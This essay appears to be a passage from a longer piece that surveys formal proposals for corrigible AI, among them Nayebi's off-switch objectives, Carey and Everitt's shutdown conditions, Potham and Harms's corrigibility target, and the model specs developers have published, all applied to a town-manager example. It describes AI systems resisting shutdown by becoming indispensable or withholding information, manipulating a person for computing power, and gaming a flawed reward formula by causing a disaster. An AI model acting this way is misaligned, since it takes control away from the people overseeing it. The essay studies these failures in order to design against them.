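| Boundary plus floor, boundary prevails | Avoid crossings, and keep every plan above its floor or offer help that would | Keeps a boat at the door | Must offer the operation |
| Strict order, crossings first | Minimise crossings, then protect options | Keeps a boat at the door | Operates, if her permission means it isn't a crossing |
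| Strict order, options first | Protect options, by crossing if necessary | Carries her out | Operates |
| Options as an alarm | Avoid crossings, and stop before causing a loss | May offer a boat or do nothing | May operate or decline |

### Nayebi's five objectives

The most developed formal work on a strict order concerns an off switch, not a person's plans. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI assistant five scores, from most to least important:

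1. Deference: +1 for waiting for a human's approval, and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the assistant asserts is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing the prospects of a list of other goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. This adapts attainable utility preservation to an assistant that can't see the whole state of the world.
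5. Usefulness: the reward for the task, which lies between −B and B.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ far enough apart to act like a strict order of priority. If B is 1 and the smallest impact penalty above zero is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An assistant that acts without approval loses 2 × 10 = 20 points. Waiting leaves the switch as it was, so the assistant could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for usefulness by not waiting. That is 19 in all, less than the 20 it would lose, so it waits. If the impact penalty could be as small as 0.01, the fourth weight would have to exceed 200.

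Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth, has no measured impact on the listed goals, and only then pursues its task. This holds even if the human judges badly or sees less than the assistant does. But the paper also proves that obedience and benefit are logically independent, so an obedient assistant can do harm overall and a disobedient one can do good. To guarantee benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever she has reason to expect harm, and that switching it off at the start does no harm on average.

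Ana's case lasts for years, and the theorem for many rounds is much weaker. It covers an assistant that has learned its scores imperfectly and can create other agents, which inherit the same five objectives. Nayebi assumes that certain safety margins all exceed

$$\frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5.$$

One of these margins can't exceed α₄, and α₄ is less than a quarter of B_max. So 2γ/(1−γ) must be below ¼, which requires a discount γ below 1/9. With monthly rounds, the assistant would have to give next month less than a ninth of the weight it gives this month. The theorem's limit on the chance of failure also multiplies the assistant's errors by a factor that exceeds 30 billion after twelve rounds. The theorem guarantees benefit only if usefulness is at least B in every round. Since usefulness can't exceed B, the guarantee applies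 only to an assistant that is perfectly useful and makes no errors.

Tampering is a separate problem. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the rules after someone has hacked it. But it is feasible to check whether the agent breaks them within a limited number of steps.

The framework uses capacity as an alarm, because the assistant gains nothing by accumulating options. A designer could protect Ana by adding her eight plans to the list of other goals. But the impact penalty applies to gains as well as losses and takes priority over usefulness, so the assistant would leave a landslide on her road instead of clearing it. The truthfulness score checks only whether each statement is true, so Nayebi relies on the impact penalty to stop true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. A true but misleading statement that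 leads Ana to plan 1, which she can drop next year, would probably pass both tests.

### Knowing when to say stop

An off switch is of little use to Ana if she can't tell when to press it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore combine obedience with a condition on the human. They call an AI shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements:

- Obedience: if the human asks it to shut down, it does, along with any agents it has created.
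- Vigilance: the AI ensures that she asks whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to do worse if it continues than if it stops.
- Caution: shutting it down leaves her, on average, no worse off than some neutral level.

They prove that such an AI leaves Ana at or above the neutral level on average, because she stops it whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and stopping is safe. Without caution, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the neutral level is Ana's life before the manager arrived, caution also sets a minimum that doesn't fall as she comes to depend on the manager.

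Carey and Everitt also show that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change in the person's goals and behaviour that leaves her vigilant. This link between control and options is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine the two protections, although it concerns a single decision about whether the AI should stop.

Ana can be vigilant without knowing everything the manager knows. Suppose the manager's project is worth 10 to her with 80% probability and −20 otherwise, and stopping it is worth 0. If she can't tell which case she is in, continuing is worth 4 on average, so a vigilant Ana lets the project continue. If the manager told her, she would stop it in the bad case and average 8. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information, but their definition seems to allow that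 here. They acknowledge that an AI can meet their requirements and still manipulate people in other ways if it also provides enough benefit, as when an AI cures cancer and also manipulates a person into giving it more computing power.

Their algorithm has the same form as the first structure, maximising any chosen reward subject to the three requirements. But vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for the person, which is hard to specify. A designer who could specify it could tell the AI to maximise it directly, and would have much less need for a human with an off switch. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the human, and penalties for large or irreversible effects.

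### Making the person's control the only aim

All these structures give the AI some other aim and then restrain it. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose removing the other aim. Their AI's only objective is to empower a designated person, the principal, to understand, guide, correct and shut down the AI. "Empower" here refers to control over the AI, which is narrower than the influence over the world that is measured in bits.

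Potham and Harms observe that almost any goal gives a capable AI reasons to avoid shutdown, protect its goal and gather resources. Harms argues that if an AI balances corrigibility against other goals, those reasons may eventually outweigh corrigibility. But if its only goal is to keep its principal in control, the AI has no reason to resist an order to shut down. Potham and Harms also suggest that an almost corrigible AI might end up corrected, since it would try to help its principal find its remaining flaws. They propose experiments to test these ideas but report no results.

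Their examples show how strict the aim is. If the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, an AI that gives the unexpired tins to a food bank fails, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's power. An AI that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust fails for the same reason. Potham and Harms therefore also want outside safeguards, including certified principals, audits, legal liability, and technical limits on some actions regardless of orders, which bring back hard constraints.

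This protects Ana strongly if she is the principal, because a manager that signs her up for plan 1 when she asked for plan 5 has made the same mistake as the AI with the tins. If the mayor is the principal, it protects her only as far as the mayor's orders do.

Harms has since withdrawn his formula for this aim. It rewarded the AI for one number minus another, and he realised that an AI could increase its reward by making the second number very low. Suppose Ana is equally likely to want plan 1 or plan 2, and getting the plan she wants is worth 1 while getting the other is worth 0. The formula draws another wish at random, the scoring wish, and uses it to value two outcomes. The first number is the value of what happens if Ana acts on the scoring wish, and the second is the value of what happens if she acts on her real wish.

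| What the AI does | Acting on the scoring wish | Acting on her real wish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Obeys only if she acts against her real wish, and otherwise causes a disaster worth −100 | −49.5 | −100 | 50.5 |

The destructive AI scores a hundred times higher. In reality Ana acts on her own wishes, so she always gets the disaster. Harms considered dropping the subtracted number, but without it an AI might gather power whenever its orders were unclear. He now thinks the formula is useful only as a warning, and notes that none of the researchers who read it had spotted the problem.

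He still favours the aim but is now less confident that developers could reach it by gradual correction. An AI that behaves almost corrigibly might need a completely different design to become fully corrigible, and tests may stop revealing flaws long before the flaws are gone. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion with Harms, the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen doubts that early attempts at this approach would make a superintelligent AI behave better.

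### A combined rule in Ana's town

The following rule borrows from several of these proposals:

1. The manager never crosses Ana's boundary without her permission.
2. If Ana wants any of her eight plans when she fills out the form, that plan must succeed at least 98% as often as it did before the manager came.
3. The manager gains nothing by raising these chances further. Otherwise, it does what Ana asks.
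4. If keeping a plan available would require a crossing that Ana refuses, offering help is enough.

| The manager's move | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put plan 1 first on the form | Forbidden | If she wants plan 5, her habit of ticking the first box leaves her a 10% chance of getting it |
| Persuade her with true statements | Allowed | She could still have any plan she wanted |
| Forbid plan 8 | Forbidden | Its chance of success falls to zero |
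| Buy the roads | Allowed | Every road is still open |
| Add a dozen cover colours | Allowed | No plan becomes less likely to succeed, and the manager gains nothing |

The rule takes account of Ana's habit, so it catches the reordered form. The form can still pass if she is undecided when she picks it up, because the order of the plans then helps determine what she wants.

Persuasion is the largest gap. The rule could protect whatever Ana wanted before the manager spoke to her, but like Harms's penalty on value change, that would discourage honest conversation.

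Plan 8 makes the gap worse. The rule has to exempt losses that follow from Ana's own choice, because otherwise the manager would have to stop her from choosing plan 8. A manager that talks her into plan 8 therefore no longer has to keep the other seven plans available.

The rule allows the manager to buy the roads because it covers what the manager does with them, not what it could do. Together, the two shutdown proposals would help here by giving people some power over the manager. Nayebi's second objective would keep an off switch working, and Carey and Everitt's caution would require that the town still function after someone pressed it. But if only the mayor can press the switch, Ana still depends on the mayor's goodwill.

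### What developers have published

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, deals with the same subject in words and examples, without setting a number of bits, a list of goals or a baseline. One of the five core values in the version of 29 October 2026 is human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Anthropic's constitution, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares with the Spec, is also a set of written principles.

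Under the wording quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), though, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may help a user think again before sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a chocolate cake. The model would violate the Spec by placing the order straight away or by flatly refusing, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report. It should check whether the user means to make an exception. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model should not ask if the order is for cupcakes for their child's class.

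The Spec also contains hard limits and an order of priorities. For example, an agent booking a business trip with a $4,000 budget may not exceed it, even if that would serve the user. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the Spec ranks its principles in five levels, and no instruction in a conversation can override the top one. That level includes a duty to cooperate when authorised people correct the model or shut it down. The October version moved the requirement to control side effects from the top level to a lower one, where users can waive it.

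OpenAI has also tried to limit the model's benevolence. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously, because it values human autonomy. A manager built this way would have less reason to favour plan 1.

These describe intended behaviour, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect them. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have several reasons for the same answer, so they don't show what a model should do in a hard case. The cake example is fairly easy, because the user has stated both wishes and the model only has to ask which one applies.
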